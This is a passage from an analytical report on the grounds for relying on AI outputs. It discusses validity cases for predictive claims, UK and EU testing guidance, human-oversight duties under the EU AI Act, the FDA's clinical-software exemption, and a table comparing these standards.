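The records can establish *p*(*o*), but many versions of *q* fit them equally well. If the insurer has recorded 20 frauds per 1,000 claims in a street, there may have been 20 frauds, all detected, or 100, of which it detected a fifth. A model can predict the records perfectly without showing which is true. To find out, the insurer would need other evidence, such as a full investigation of claims picked at random.

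An assessor would then reach one of four findings. If the claim has no defensible meaning, the organisation must reformulate or withdraw it. If there is too little evidence, the organisation must gather more, narrow the use or hold back. If the evidence supports a limited use, only that use may go ahead. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the organisation must suspend reliance and reconsider past decisions.

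Mukundan and colleagues consider an employer that automatically rejects applicants with a low predicted chance of staying a year. Its managers describe a low score as a sign of poor diligence. Even an accurate forecast would not show poor diligence, because people also leave over bad working conditions or better offers. The employer would have to stop making that claim. It would also have to stop the automatic rejections until it had evidence about applicants in general, since its data cover only people it hired.

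Mukundan and colleagues derive the duty to justify such claims from the dignity and autonomy that India's Supreme Court protected in its 2017 privacy ruling, *Puttaswamy*. This extends the ruling, which did not require validity cases. They also reject any universal accuracy threshold, so much depends on the assessor's judgement. Nobody has yet shown that two assessors with the same evidence would reach the same finding, and Mukundan and colleagues list this among the questions to test.

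### Tests without a pass mark

Existing rules leave similar room for judgement. Yorke also analysed 37 documents on public bodies' use of AI, 19 from the UK and 18 from the EU, that were current in October 2026. Both the UK and EU documents require, expect or recommend testing before use, monitoring afterwards and human review when the stakes are high, but they mostly let the organisation choose the measure and the passing score.

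The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to define in advance measures and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's purpose, and to test the system against them. It does not set the threshold values. One British testing framework gives a figure, more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable to reviewers, but only as an illustration. A guide by several national audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times, without specifying how much disagreement is too much. None of the passages Yorke cites addresses whether an organisation may raise its reported accuracy by leaving out disputed cases.

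It makes sense to leave such choices to the organisation, because an acceptable error rate for sorting letters would be far too high for stopping benefits, and the organisation usually knows its task better than a legislator does. But it also has an interest in choosing a test it will pass. Yorke suggests a short assurance record listing the intended use, the version tested, the cases left out, the results, the rule for human review and anything untested. Anyone who can see the record could then judge whether the standard suits the task.

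Yorke studied what the documents require, not whether anyone complies. AI assistants helped code the passages. Yorke checked every entry but reports no measure of agreement between independent coders.

### Human oversight and reviewable reasons

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For most remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

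These duties do not yet apply. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, public benefits, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not settling a claim for a dented car.

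Some software that advises health professionals falls outside the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) regulation of medical devices. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when she diagnoses or treats a patient. To allow this, the FDA advises developers to describe in plain language what the software is for, which patient data it uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how well they tested it. In guidance it revised in January 2026, the agency also said it did not intend to enforce the device rules against some software that offers a single recommendation, where only one option is clinically appropriate.

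This condition determines whether the FDA regulates the software, not whether a physician was right to follow it. Software that analyses medical images is a device whether or not a radiologist can follow its reasoning, so the Swedish mammography system would be one. The developer of a device has to satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective. American law thus accepts two kinds of grounds: reasons the clinician can examine herself and evidence an institution has examined for her. The exemption can still be too generous in practice, because a physician with three minutes per patient may never review the basis of a recommendation, even if she could in principle.

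### Comparison with the four questions

Nobody wrote these standards to answer the four questions of the working definition, and none of them fully covers all four.

| Standard | Is the output supported? | Is the support current? | May this actor act? | Is it enough for the stakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justifiable reliance | Investigate only after a warning sign | A known change is a warning sign | Not addressed | Hardly considered |
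| Opinion 512 | Verify in proportion to tool and task | Not for a single output | The lawyer stays responsible | Partly, through the task |
| The NEH ruling | Not decisive | Not addressed | Decisive | Not addressed |
| Validity case | Yes, for each claim | New tests after specified changes | Left to other law | Yes |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Testing and oversight | Monitoring of the system | Overseers need authority to intervene | Partly, through the risk class |

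The column on current support is the weakest. Monitoring a system can reveal that its error rate has risen, but not that a garage revised one estimate. Between people, the law of fraud requires someone who gives information and then learns that it is no longer true to say so before the other person acts on it. A garage that finds more damage therefore has to tell the insurer, but a model that processed the earlier estimate does not send a correction.

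The NEH ruling also shows a gap in the working definition. Suppose the officials had read every application, applied a careful definition of DEI and labelled each grant correctly, and NEH's chairman had made the final decisions himself. The answer to all four questions might then seem to be yes, but the terminations would still have been unlawful, because the Constitution forbids cancelling a grant for its viewpoint. The third question therefore has to cover the reason for acting as well as the action. A handler may be entitled to refuse a $4,800 claim because the policy had lapsed, but not because of the claimant's religion, even if the model's output about that religion is correct.
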